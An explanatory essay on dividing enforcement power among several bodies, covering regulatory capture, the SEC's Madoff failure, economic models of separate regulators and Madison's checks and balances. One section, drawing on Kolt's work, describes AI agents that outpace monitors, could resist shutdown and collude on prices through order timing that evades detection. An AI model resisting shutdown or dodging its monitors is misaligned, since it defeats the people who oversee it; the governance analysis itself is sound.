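# Dividing enforcement power so that no single enforcer can be captured: separation of powers and polycentric governance

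## Why a single enforcer is a weak point

Divided enforcement means giving the power to investigate, judge and punish rule-breaking to several independent bodies instead of one. The reasoning is that anyone who wants to escape a rule has to win over or outwit whoever enforces it, and several enforcers ought to be harder to win over than one. National constitutions apply this idea to governments, and communities that share a forest, a fishery or an irrigation canal often develop something similar without a constitution. Lawyers and computer scientists now face a version of the same problem with AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as buying, coding or messaging, with little human direction.

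Here, an enforcement body is any organisation or system with the power to investigate, judge or punish rule-breaking. The regulated party is whoever the rules bind, such as a firm, an official, a resource user, or an AI agent together with its owner.

Separation of powers means giving different public functions, such as making, applying and judging rules, to different bodies. At the national level, a legislature typically makes the law, an executive applies it and courts judge disputes about it. Checks and balances are additional powers that let each body block, review or expose the others, and James Madison built his defence of the US Constitution on them.

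Polycentric governance is rule by many formally independent centres of authority that overlap and adjust to one another. Different centres can have the same job. On one stretch of coast, for example, a fishing cooperative, a village council and a national agency might all have the power to fine the same boat. Much of the evidence on such systems comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues.

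### What an enforcement body does

Setting rules, monitoring, judging and punishing are four different jobs, but one office often does all of them. A town's food inspectorate, for example, sets the maximum temperature for restaurant fridges, sends people to check them, decides whether a fridge two degrees too warm on a hot afternoon counts as a violation, and closes the kitchen if it does.

Penalties depend on that office. Suppose breaking a rule brings a gain of *g*, the penalty is *F*, and the office detects and punishes a violation with probability *p*. A party that cares only about money will keep the rule when *pF* is greater than *g*. Legislators can set any *F* by statute, but if nobody watches for violations or nobody collects the penalty, *p* is zero and so is the expected penalty. Rewards work the same way, since somebody has to check who earned them and pay them out.

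In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) argued that rules can need an enforcer even when they lead to a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing only his or her own strategy. Some economists had concluded that such rules need no enforcer, but that holds only if players confine themselves to legal moves. Real players also have illegal moves, and Hurwicz called the game that includes both the "true game". By his definition, enforcement succeeds when the outcomes of the true game make illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones. He thought it too demanding to require this for every player whatever the others do, because a normally law-abiding person may lose by obeying when everyone else cheats.

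New York City ticketed United Nations diplomats' cars, but diplomatic immunity meant that it could not make them pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets worth over $18 million. In October 2002 the State Department let the city enforce its existing parking rules and fines by removing the diplomatic plates from cars with many unpaid tickets. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, found that violations then fell by about 98 percent. The Kuwaiti mission, the worst offender, went from 249 unpaid violations per diplomat per year to 0.15.

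The simple formula does not explain everything in these data. Diplomats from some countries, including Norway, behaved very well with no enforcement at all, which Fisman and Miguel attribute to norms they brought from home. But those norms weakened over time. Violations rose the longer a diplomat stayed in New York, and rose most among diplomats from countries with little corruption. The data also count only unpaid tickets, so a diplomat who parked as badly as before but started paying would no longer appear in them.

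An enforcer of rules may itself need an enforcer. Hurwicz considered the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who guards the guards, and observed that each added layer of guards needs another above it until the capacity for guarding runs out. He was still fairly optimistic, because voters can remove a corrupt supervisor, some officials are honest, and ambitious officials may expose corruption to advance their careers. He also imagined three guards in a circle, each watching the next, with nobody at the top. This arrangement works if being watched keeps each guard honest, which is a large assumption.

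### Capture

An enforcement body is captured when it comes to serve the party it regulates instead of the public. A captured body may under-enforce, by failing to act against a real violation, or over-enforce, by acting where there was no violation or for its own gain. Honest bodies also make both kinds of mistakes, so neither proves capture.

The best-known explanation of capture comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries, as a rule, acquire their own regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He treated regulation as something governments sell. Political parties control the state's power to coerce, and they need votes and resources, which an industry can offer.

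Stigler argued that a single industry can outbid the public, even though the public is larger and loses more, because each person's loss is too small to fight over. By his figures, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion or more a year. Spread over roughly 200 million people, that comes to about $25 each, which is too little for anyone to study oil policy or hire a lobbyist. Elections do not solve the problem, because a voter gets one choice every few years that covers hundreds of policies. A politician who turns down ten large industries gains ten well-funded opponents, while the people who benefit from each refusal hardly notice. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler drew on Mancur Olson's argument that a compact group of producers can organise and share the costs of a campaign more easily than a scattered public.

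Some of the rules Stigler describes are hard to explain except as protection for established businesses. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. By the time Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not admitted a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

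Stigler's statistical evidence is weaker. Across the states, truck weight limits were looser where railway hauls were longer, and Stigler took this as a sign of railway influence, because trucks threatened the railways mainly on short routes. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, offer another explanation, which is that thinly populated states would have both longer hauls and fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. They add that his theory does not easily explain the deregulation of airlines and trucking in the late 1970s and early 1980s, or the environmental and consumer rules that were adopted despite industry opposition.

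Their criticism that Stigler hardly distinguished legislators from agency staff matters more for enforcement. Most of his argument is about how an industry gets a favourable rule written, and an inspector deciding whether to report a violation is in a different position. A narrower version of his argument still applies to inspectors. Where leniency brings large gains to a few and small losses to many, the few will put more money and effort into influencing the enforcer, though they will not always succeed.

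The plainest way to capture an enforcer is to bribe its staff. In 2020 a grand jury indicted six people over payments to staff at Amazon, which suspends outside sellers who break the rules of its online marketplace. According to *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, 2020), the defendants paid over $100,000 to at least ten employees and contractors and obtained competitive benefits worth more than $100 million. The bribed staff allegedly under-enforced the rules by putting back on sale dietary supplements that Amazon had suspended after safety complaints and electronics that it had flagged as flammable. They also allegedly over-enforced the rules by using their access to suspend competitors' accounts. Some helped draft the appeals that they then approved. According to the U.S. Department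 of Justice, two of the six later admitted conspiring to pay bribes to get suspended sellers reinstated and to attack other merchants.

Career incentives can influence an enforcer as a bribe does, without an illegal payment. An inspector who hopes to join a firm in three years has a reason to please it now. Stigler suspected that a similar incentive helps explain why Congress has so many lawyers. He reasoned that because everyone employs lawyers, an industry can reward a congressman who is a lawyer by sending business to his firm, but would have to bribe one who is a physician.

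An enforcement body may also depend on the industry for information. If the firms supply the data, explain the equipment and draft the technical standards, the body ends up judging them by what they tell it, and it has reason not to antagonise its only source. A shared outlook is even harder to detect. Inspectors who trained alongside a firm's engineers and work with them every day may sincerely come to believe that whatever suits the firm is safe for the public. Stigler proposed changing the political support behind a regulatory commission and paying its members on a basis unrelated to their services to the industry. Better pay rules would help against bribes and job offers, but would do little about an inspector who already agrees with the firm.

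### Being outgrown

An enforcement body is outgrown when it is still loyal but can no longer detect or stop what the regulated party does. This lowers *p* in the formula above.

The nearest well-documented case of a loyal enforcer failing is the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) failure to stop Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, which cost investors billions of dollars. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, conducted five probes and received six substantive complaints without stopping him, according to ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says*. The agency's internal watchdog looked for signs of capture. Its report, the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, found no evidence that any financial or other improper connection with Madoff had influenced the staff who examined his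 firm. The watchdog blamed incompetence. Inexperienced staff accepted answers that seemed implausible, and Madoff tightly controlled who spoke to them, according to CBS News' *Watchdog*. Investors then took the SEC's failure to find anything as a sign that the business was legitimate, so a loyal enforcer that missed the fraud was arguably worse for them than no enforcer.

More experienced examiners might well have caught Madoff, however. His case shows that a regulator's loyalty is not enough, but a regulator is fully outgrown only when ordinary training and effort cannot close the gap in ability.

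AI agents could open such a gap. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) examines what happens when lawyers apply the usual methods for controlling a human representative (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) to software that can pursue an open-ended goal. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent then plans and carries out the task with tools such as search engines and spreadsheets.

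An AI agent is hard to monitor when it acts faster than people can follow and in more places than they can watch. People may also be unable to reconstruct why it chose one action over another, and in business there is often no agreed standard for a good decision. Kolt cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who argue that it is circular to rely on humans to check systems whose purpose is to outperform humans. He finds it promising, though potentially perilous, to have other AI agents do the monitoring. Those monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, and people who trust them may stop checking for themselves.

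AI agents are also harder to punish than human representatives. A principal can dismiss a human representative, a court can fine or imprison them, and a bad reputation can keep them from getting future work. An AI agent does not by default value money, liberty or reputation. Shutting it down may be costly if a business depends on it, and some agents may be able to resist. Developers could try to make agents value money or freedom so that penalties would deter them, but Kolt warns that an agent protecting its own finances would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

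These difficulties mostly concern penalties aimed at the agent itself. Its owner is usually a person or a firm, and owners mind fines, which is one reason Kolt's own proposals include legal liability. But somebody must still notice the violation and trace it to the right agent before the owner can be fined.

### A marketplace with one authority

In a hypothetical online wholesale marketplace, several hundred firms use AI agents to buy and sell. One body, the market authority, writes the rules, reads the trading logs, judges complaints and suspends agents. One rule bans coordinating prices. Five of the firms could together earn an extra $24 million a year by breaking it, which would cost each of 200,000 buyers $10 a month. The penalty is $60 million, so the scheme becomes profitable once the authority's chance of catching and punishing it within the year drops below 40 percent (40 percent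 of $60 million is $24 million). At first the chance is 50 percent, so the expected penalty is $30 million and the firms obey.

The five firms could capture the authority cheaply. They have up to $24 million a year to spend and only one office to influence, while no buyer will investigate over $10 a month. They could pay the analyst who reads the logs or hint to the authority's director about a future job. They could lend the engineers who maintain its log-reading software, until the authority cannot run it without them. Its staff might also talk to the big firms so often that they come to regard matching prices as normal efficient trading. Whichever method works, the same office controls every later step. A buyer's complaint goes to colleagues of the people who ignored the logs. If the complaint becomes embarrassing, the authority can redefine coordination so that the scheme is legal. If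 a sixth firm undercuts the five, the authority can suspend its agents for an invented violation, and no other body can hear an appeal.

Now suppose instead that everyone at the authority stays honest. The firms upgrade their agents every few months and trading speeds up, but the analysts read only as many logs as before, a shrinking share of the total. The agents stop exchanging messages about prices and instead keep prices high through the timing and size of their orders, so each trade looks lawful on its own. The chance of punishment falls from 50 percent to 30 percent, the expected penalty drops to $18 million, and price-fixing becomes profitable. An analyst who becomes suspicious may find that the five firms' agents handle a third of all trade, so suspending them would cut off other firms' supplies.

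Buyers would see high prices and no suspensions in both cases. If there were a second authority with its own staff and budget, the five firms would have to corrupt it too. But if it read the same logs with the same tools, it would overlook the same pattern of orders.

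## Choosing what to divide

A second enforcement body helps only if rule-breakers cannot capture it in exactly the same way as the first. A designer can make the bodies differ by giving them different functions or information, or by having them act at different stages. Communities that share forests and fisheries often divide enforcement by territory as well. Each kind of division guards against a different kind of failure.

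### Dividing by function

Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), distinguished the power to make laws, the power to carry them out and the power to judge crimes and disputes. He thought it dangerous to combine any two of them. A ruler who both makes and executes the laws may write tyrannical laws to execute them tyrannically. A judge who also makes the law has arbitrary control over people's lives, because he can change the law to fit the case before him. A judge who also commands the executive can use its force against the people he tries. According to *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers* (Vile, 1998), Montesquieu did not invent the doctrine and took much of it from English writers, including John Locke, but he put new emphasis on the judiciary.

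In the wholesale marketplace, dividing by function would stop some of the worst abuses. If a separate body wrote the rules, the market authority could not redefine price coordination after an embarrassing complaint. A separate tribunal for appeals would let the sixth firm challenge its suspension before people who had no part in the decision. Australia divides the regulation of its electricity networks similarly. One commission writes the rules and another body applies them, although the line between the two jobs is not always clear.

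Montesquieu mostly feared over-enforcement by oppressive officials. Dividing power by function does less to prevent under-enforcement, because a tribunal can only judge the cases that reach it. If one office still does all the monitoring, the five price-fixing firms can bribe the analyst who reads the logs, and even an honest tribunal will never hear of them.

A strict division would also be hard to maintain. Critics of the proposed US Constitution complained that it mixed the three powers, for instance by giving the president a veto over laws. Madison replied in *The Federalist 47* (1788) that they had misread Montesquieu. Montesquieu's model of a free government was Britain's, where the king could veto laws and appointed the judges, and one house of the legislature was the highest court of appeal. Madison argued that Montesquieu could hardly have meant that the branches must have no part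 in each other's work, only that liberty is lost when the same people hold the *whole* power of two branches. Madison also found that none of the American state constitutions he reviewed kept the branches completely apart. Maryland's required them to be "forever separate and distinct", yet its legislature chose the head of the executive.

A few days later, in *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison went further and argued that some overlap is necessary, because each branch needs some control over the others, or the strongest will gradually take over their work. He called limits that exist only in writing "parchment barriers". In a republic, he expected the legislature to be the branch most likely to take over the others' work, because its powers are broad and hard to define and it controls the pay of officials in the other branches.

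His first example was Virginia, whose constitution explicitly separated the branches. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, complained that the legislature had nevertheless decided disputes that belonged to the courts and had got into the habit of directing the executive. He did not think its many members made it safer, because "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one." Judges and executive officials were unlikely to resist the legislature because they depended on it for their pay, and some for their jobs.

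Madison's other example was Pennsylvania, where the Council of Censors met in 1783 and 1784 to check whether the government had obeyed the state constitution. It found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing them for the public, violated the right to trial by jury, and changed judges' salaries, which the constitution required to be fixed.

Madison chose these two examples while campaigning for ratification, so they are not a fair sample, and he admitted that the war explained some of Pennsylvania's violations. But a body that controls another's salaries can use them to influence it, whatever the constitution requires. A tribunal for the marketplace would therefore need a budget that the market authority could not cut. It would also need some power over the authority, such as the power to order an investigation that the authority had refused to open. Its members might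 not want to use that power, a problem Madison took up in *The Federalist 51*.

### Dividing by information

Economists came to the subject much later. In *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions*, Estache and Martimort argue that economists should stop treating a government as a single actor and study it as many bodies, each with its own constituency and tools. Much of this work is about firms that know their own costs better than the government does.

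Suppose a government pays a water company to supply a city. The company's costs may be high or low, and only the company knows which. If they are low, it can claim they are high and keep the difference, which equals the gap in cost per unit times the number of units. Economists call this extra profit an information rent. Taxpayers fund this rent, so the government hires a regulator to look for proof of the true cost.

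The regulator may or may not find proof. In the usual version of the model, it cannot forge proof but can hide it, so the company can offer a side deal, secretly rewarding the regulator for its silence. To prevent the deal, the government has to pay the regulator at least as much for handing in the proof as the company would pay for hiding it.

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models a government that splits the monitoring of a firm among several regulators. Every regulator would take a bribe if it paid better than reporting, but each sees only part of what the firm hides, and so has to strike any side deal without knowing what the others have found.

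A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the water company hides that its pumps use less power than it claims and that its pipes will last longer. While both facts stay hidden, it earns an extra $10 million. If the government learns only one, it tightens the contract and the extra profit falls to $3 million. If it learns both, the extra profit falls to zero. Assume also that a bribe is worth its full amount to whoever receives it.

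The first case is a single regulator with access to everything. If it has proof of both facts, the company will pay up to $10 million for its silence, so the government must offer a reward of at least $10 million. If it has proof of only one, the company will pay up to $7 million, because silence lets the company keep $10 million instead of $3 million. The regulator knows what proof it has, so it knows how much to ask for.

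Now suppose an energy regulator can examine only the pumps, an engineering regulator can examine only the pipes, and the energy regulator finds proof. If the engineering regulator has found nothing, the energy regulator's silence is again worth $7 million. But if the engineering regulator also has proof and reports it, the company will be down to $3 million anyway, so the energy regulator's silence is worth only $3 million. The company knows which situation it is in, but the energy regulator does not. To make a demand the company will accept in either case, the energy regulator can ask for no more than $3 million.

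A reward of $3 million is then enough to keep each regulator honest. The government pays $3 million instead of $7 million when one fact comes to light, and $6 million instead of $10 million when both do.

Laffont and Martimort state that this result depends on the regulators making only offers that the firm accepts whatever its characteristics. They report that the result survives changes in the firm's preferences and in the order of moves as long as this condition holds.

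Without it, the saving can disappear. In the example, the energy regulator might gamble by demanding $7 million, which the company would pay only if the engineering regulator had no proof. If the energy regulator could still hand in its proof after a refusal and collect the usual reward, it would lose nothing by trying. The government would then have to raise a flat reward to $7 million for each regulator, and when both found proof it would pay $14 million, more than the single regulator would have cost. The gamble is less attractive if a refusal puts the reward at risk, for example because the company might expose the demand. If the regulator would lose its reward after a refusal, and there is a 40 percent chance that the other regulator has nothing, demanding $7 million brings in $2.8 million on average, which is less than a certain $3 million.

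Reducing the rewards needed to keep regulators honest has a second benefit. When those rewards are expensive, a government can reduce the temptation to collude by buying less from firms that claim high costs, since the information rent grows with quantity, but people then get less of the service than they should. Laffont (2000) notes in *Multiregulation and Development* that separation makes side deals harder, which lets the government distort its contracts less.

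Laffont acknowledged that the main weakness of this work is that it mostly assumes regulators will not collude. If the energy and engineering regulators could pool what they know and bargain freely, they would act as one regulator and the saving would disappear. The government can make such a deal harder by controlling who has access to what. Laffont also warned against having two regulators supervise each other, because they can easily agree not to report each other. Hurwicz's three guards in a circle are a little safer, because all three would have to join such an agreement.

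Dividing information can also keep an official from ending a search too soon. Laffont describes a model by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in which evidence exists both for and against a project, and the government can reward officials only according to the final decision. An official who has found evidence for the project has no reason to look for evidence against it, because finding any would prevent the decision that earns the reward. The government gets a better search by appointing one official to argue for the project and another to argue against it. Laffont's example is a finance ministry that looks for reasons not to spend while other ministries look for reasons to spend.

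In the marketplace, dividing by information would mean giving one body the trading logs and another, say, the firms' payment records and internal messages. Giving both bodies the same logs would achieve little, because each could work out what the other had found. Dividing by information makes a regulator harder to capture, but it can also make it easier for the five firms to outgrow. If the evidence of their coordination appears only when someone compares the logs with the payment records, two bodies that never share data may both miss it.

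### Dividing by stage

When there is only one important fact to find, such as whether a chemical plant maintained its safety valves, a government can still have different bodies look for it at different times. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) compares a single monitor that works both before and after an accident with two separate monitors, one for each stage.

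In their model, a firm can pay for safety precautions that make an accident less likely. It has too few assets to cover the damage from an accident, so the government has to motivate it with a reward for operating without one. The reward can represent money, softer future regulation or a better reputation. The first monitor sometimes inspects the firm before any accident. The firm loses the reward if this monitor reports carelessness, so a careless firm has a reason to bribe it. The second monitor sometimes investigates after an accident and, if it is a separate body, may discover the bribe as well as the carelessness.

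Hiriart and colleagues assume that larger bribes are harder to hide, so a larger share of the money is lost on the way. The firm therefore wants to spread its bribe evenly over every possible outcome. It can do this with a single monitor, because the official who took the bribe also runs the investigation after an accident and keeps quiet. With two monitors, a successful investigation would expose any payment made in that event. The firm has to spread the same expected amount over the remaining outcomes, which makes each payment larger and more wasteful.

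A second invented example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose hiding its carelessness is worth $2 million to the firm on average, and a bribe of *b* million dollars is worth only *b* − 0.1*b*² million to the monitor who receives it. With one monitor, the firm can offer $2 million in every case. This is worth $1.6 million to the monitor, so the government has to pay $1.6 million for an honest report. With two monitors, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an accident happens and the second monitor uncovers the bribe. The firm can then pay only in the other 80 percent of cases, so it can offer $2.5 million in each for the same average payment. Each bribe is worth $1.875 million to the first monitor, or $1.5 million on average across all cases. The cost of an honest report therefore falls slightly, from $1.6 million to $1.5 million.

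In this model, the second monitor investigates after an accident, when the firm has already lost its reward and has nothing else to lose, so the investigation cannot punish it further. The investigation is worthwhile only because it makes the first monitor harder to bribe. If all monitors were honest, it would be a waste of money. The model leaves out that real investigators also find technical causes and help to prevent the next accident.

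The advantage disappears if large bribes are no harder to pay, dollar for dollar, than small ones. Hiriart and colleagues also rule out deals between the two monitors, and in their main version they assume the firm and the first monitor expect the second to be honest. When they let the firm plan to bribe both, the government has to pay the second monitor too, and separation is sure to be better only if inspections before an accident are likely enough to succeed.

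Hiriart and colleagues give two examples of governments making this choice in opposite directions. Canada's Department of Transport used to set aviation safety standards, license airlines and crews, run airports and air traffic control, and investigate crashes, so an investigator might have had to blame their own department. As concern about the department's independence grew, the government created a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board to investigate accidents. The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for cleaning up radioactive waste, instead merged the enforcement work of two offices, one that mainly looked after compliance and one that mainly investigated accidents. The model casts doubt on that merger, but the paper offers no data on whether safety improved or worsened in either country.

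Dividing by stage may also help when the first body is loyal but too slow. Analysts who watch the marketplace in real time have seconds to judge an order. A later body that reviews a whole year can compare thousands of orders and see whether prices stayed high when costs fell, but it would find the violation only after buyers had paid the high prices.

### What division costs

A second body needs its own offices, staff and budget, and it may repeat the first one's work. Caro Burnett and Carrasco (2011), in *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm*, modelled two regulators overseeing the same firm. When the regulators did not fully coordinate, they monitored the firm more in total but set more lenient cost targets, which put less pressure on it to be efficient.

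Separate regulators may also ignore their effects on each other. In *The Regulation of Interdependent Markets*, Fiocco and Scarpa consider two monopolies whose products are partial substitutes, such as rail and motorway travel. If regulators know the firms' costs, a single regulator sets both prices equal to the cost of supplying one more unit. Two regulators each set a lower price, and the government covers the losses with subsidies. For example, if a unit costs $10, nobody would pay more than $20, and the products are substitutes to a degree of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, their formula for two regulators gives a price of $7. Consumers gain from the lower prices, but taxpayers lose more.

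Their conclusion can change when firms hide their costs and lobby their regulators. Two firms with the same regulator can share the expense of influencing it. If sharing makes their lobbying cheap enough, separate regulators may be better for society despite the bad pricing. So the same two industries might need one regulator in a country where lobbying is weak and two where it is strong.

Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, modeled a move from one regulator to two. The move reduces the firm's information rent, which is good for taxpayers, but it also reduces efficiency. This loss of efficiency is simply a drawback if the government can make binding promises, but it can become a benefit if the government can't.

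However, governments often cannot bind themselves to their promises. Suppose the marketplace promises a reduced fine to any firm that confesses to fixing prices. Once a firm confesses, the marketplace has the evidence and may be tempted to demand the full fine. Firms that expect this will not confess. The same problem arises when a government promises to let an efficient company keep some of its profit, then cuts the price after learning how low the company's costs are. Martimort found that separate regulators make it harder to renegotiate the original terms, which makes the promise more credible. Separate regulators may therefore work better over ten years, even if the arrangement looks clumsy in any single year.

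Laffont argued that separate regulators tend to be more valuable in developing countries, where public money is more costly to raise and firms can hide more. But the same conditions make it harder to stop the regulators from colluding, and every additional regulator has to be staffed from the same few experts. He called it "quite acrobatic" to draw any recommendation from so many conflicting arguments, but suggested starting with fairly centralised regulation of technical industries such as electricity and telecommunications. Local authorities would handle matters that need local knowledge and less expertise, such as water management, and regulation would be divided further as the supply of skilled staff grows.

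### When one body does better

Let *B* be what the public gains each year from a division, through less spending to keep enforcers honest, fewer ignored violations and more credible promises. Let *K* be the yearly cost of running the additional body, *D* the cost of duplicated work and *C* the loss from poorer coordination. A single integrated body does better when *B* is less than *K* + *D* + *C*.

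*B* is small when officials are hard to corrupt. In the model of Hiriart and colleagues, one honest monitor does exactly as well as two, so even a small set-up cost favours integration. *B* is also small when the separate bodies would collude anyway, or when they would all see the same evidence at the same time. *C* is large when the regulated activities affect each other, or when only someone who sees all the evidence together can detect a violation. Nobody can measure *B* or *C* precisely, and *B* is harder to measure because successful capture leaves few traces.

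The answer can differ from one task to another within the same marketplace. An appeals tribunal needs only a small staff and the files of the cases it hears, and it protects firms like the sixth one from invented charges. The case for dividing the monitoring is less clear. Price-fixing costs buyers $24 million a year, so a second monitor that reduced its likelihood by 20 percentage points would save them an average of $4.8 million a year. If that monitor cost $3 million a year to run, adding it would be worthwhile only if duplicated work and lost coordination cost less than $1.8 million a year.

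## Giving each body the means and the motive to resist the others

Even with a secure budget and real powers, the members of the marketplace's appeals tribunal could decide that opposing the market authority was not worth the trouble. Madison (1788) argued in *The Federalist 51* that officials need both the power to resist one another and a personal reason to use it.

### Madison's argument

In his earlier essays, Madison concluded that written limits do not restrain a powerful branch. He considered elections the main control on government, but thought experience had shown that voters needed other safeguards. He therefore asked how to arrange the government internally so that the people in each office could keep the others within their powers.

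Madison reasoned that each branch needs a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. Taken strictly, this would require the public to choose legislators, executives and judges through completely separate channels. Madison accepted some exceptions, partly because of the expense. He also thought that judges need unusual qualifications, so they should be chosen by whatever method best finds qualified people.

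Nor should one branch control another's pay, because that would make its independence in everything else "merely nominal".

Independent appointment and pay remove reasons to give in, but Madison thought it more important to give officials the legal means and personal motives to resist. The means are powers such as a veto, and the motive is ambition. If an official's importance depends on the powers of the office, a selfish official will defend those powers almost as well as a public-spirited one. Madison said openly that he was using rival interests to make up for a shortage of better motives.

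He also thought each branch's defences should match the danger it faced. Because he expected the legislature to dominate in a republic, he wanted to split it into two houses, elected in different ways and connected as little as possible. He thought the executive needed strengthening but doubted an absolute veto would work, because a president might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis. He suggested connecting the executive to the weaker house of the legislature, so that this house would support the executive's rights without abandoning its own branch.

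### Why appointment, pay and tenure matter so much

An inequality shows how these arrangements affect an official's decision to resist another body. Let *b* be what the official gains by resisting, in reputation, promotion or satisfaction. Let *W* be the value of keeping the job, and *q* the amount by which resisting raises the chance of losing it. A self-interested official resists when *b* is greater than *qW*.

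Suppose a member of the marketplace tribunal is nearing the end of a three-year term, and the market authority's director decides whether to reappoint her. A second term is worth $400,000 more to her than her next-best job. If ruling against the authority cuts her chance of reappointment by 50 percentage points, an honest ruling against it costs her $200,000 on average. The director does not have to threaten her or even mention the case. If someone with no interest in the ruling decided on her reappointment, ruling against the authority would barely affect her chances.

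Long tenure can partly replace independent appointment. Madison argued that judges with permanent positions would soon lose any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them, because the appointer could no longer do much to reward or punish them. But tenure works less well against a shared outlook than against threats, because the appointer can still choose someone who already agrees with it, and tenure then protects that person from removal.

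Tenure also doesn't increase *b*. A tribunal member with a guaranteed job and salary can safely overrule the authority, but can just as safely save effort by approving everything it does.

Making officials independent also makes them harder to hold to account, because nobody can dismiss them. *Executive Performance under Direct and Hierarchical Accountability Structures* (Vlaicu, 2009) compares an executive whom voters elect directly with one whom an elected legislature appoints. In the paper's model, the appointed executive can perform better, especially on complex issues, even though the legislature may have aims of its own. This result concerns performance in general, and an executive may work harder for a legislature that can dismiss it while becoming less willing to expose that legislature's misconduct.

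### When a second body makes matters worse

Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of powers and accountability*, studied officials who can use their power for their own benefit and whom voters discipline mainly through elections. According to the published version, *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997), checks and balances work by giving the executive and the legislature conflicting interests while requiring both to agree on policy. Badly separated powers can instead create a common pool problem, in which each body draws on shared funds and ignores most of the cost to everyone else.

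An invented budget illustrates the difference. A city needs $60 million of services a year and can collect at most $100 million in taxes. Its officials can divert money to themselves, and they value a dollar next year at 75 cents today. Voters cannot prevent theft during the year, but afterwards they can dismiss anyone who took more than a certain amount.

If one mayor controls everything, the mayor can collect $100 million, keep it all and lose the next election. To deter this, voters have to let the mayor divert a smaller amount every year. With a discount factor of 0.75, diverting $25 million a year is worth $25 million ÷ (1 − 0.75), or $100 million, to the mayor today, which is just enough. Residents then pay $85 million in taxes for $60 million of services.

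Now suppose a mayor and a council can each draw on the city's account without the other's consent. If each takes $20 million a year, staying in office is worth $20 million ÷ 0.25, or $80 million, to each. Either could also take $80 million at once, leaving only the other's $20 million. If they were allowed any less, each would gain more by emptying the account than by staying in office, so voters have to tolerate $40 million of diversion a year, and taxes rise to $100 million. The city is worse off than it was with one mayor because each official weighs only their own yearly share against nearly the whole account.

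The result improves if the mayor sets the total budget, the council decides how to spend it, and the mayor gets a salary but no share of what the council diverts. Voters can then tell the mayor to approve no more than $80 million. The council can steal at most that amount, and being able to divert $20 million a year, which is worth $80 million to it, is enough to deter it from stealing the whole budget. Taxes fall to $80 million because the mayor has no reason to approve a larger budget: the council would keep the extra money and voters would dismiss the mayor.

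| Arrangement | Services | Diverted | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mayor controls everything | $60 million | $25 million | $85 million |
| Mayor and council each draw on one account | $60 million | $40 million | $100 million |
| Mayor sets the total, council spends it | $60 million | $20 million | $80 million |

The saving in the last arrangement depends on the mayor and the council not trusting each other. The council could offer the mayor part of the proceeds for approving $100 million, but once it had the money it would have no reason to pay. If they could make the promise binding, they would act like one official and the diversion would return to about $25 million. In an earlier version of the paper, Persson and colleagues (1996) argue that a parliamentary democracy, where the government depends on the legislature, needs carefully designed appointment rules to prevent the two from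 colluding.

Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1998) later compared the separated powers common in presidential systems with the cohesive legislatures typical of parliamentary ones. Their model predicts that cohesive legislatures distribute spending more equally, but with more waste and higher taxes.

Enforcement bodies can share a common pool too. If two agencies can each fine the same firm and keep the money, each has a reason to fine it heavily before the other does. Such agencies would be independent and have a motive to act, but they would probably over-enforce. Sending the fines to the public treasury would remove that motive. Requiring a separate tribunal to approve each fine would also help, as long as the tribunal got no share.

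### Party loyalty

Madison assumed that ambitious legislators would defend the legislature. But a member of Congress may gain little by doing so, because any power Congress wins from the president is shared among 535 voting members. A member who opposes a president of the same party may also personally lose the party's support at the next election.

*Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, a 2006 *Harvard Law Review* article by Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, challenged Madison's assumption by arguing that officials follow their party more than their branch. The branches therefore check each other less when one party controls them all than when different parties do. According to *Legal Paper Makes Waves* in The Law School Magazine, the article caused controversy months before publication because it questioned something that American children learn in school.

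In *The Federalist 51*, Madison expected a large country to have so many competing interests that a majority would seldom unite for any purpose except justice and the general good. A national party is the kind of lasting coalition of many interests that he thought would be rare. It can win several branches at once, which gives the people in them a common interest in protecting one another.

One defense of Madison's design, The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021), argues that the separation of powers has broken down when members of Congress resist only presidents of the other party, because members should be protecting the power of Congress. This fairly describes what Madison wanted, but he promised a structure that would produce the right motives in ordinary, self-interested people. If most members put party first for decades, the structure is not producing those motives.

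Wald, a retired chief judge of a federal appeals court, and her co-author (2007) argued that Congress lacked the means to resist an overbearing executive because it had let its way of working deteriorate until it could not unite even if it wanted to. Congress has to assemble a majority before it can act, whereas a president can act alone. If Wald and her co-author are right, weaker party loyalty would not be enough to restore the checks, because a willing Congress would still be slow and disorganised.

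Another suggestion, from a newspaper column quoted by Balkinization (2006), is to elect more legislators committed to Congress as an institution. Such legislators would help, but Madison designed his system for times when there are too few of them.

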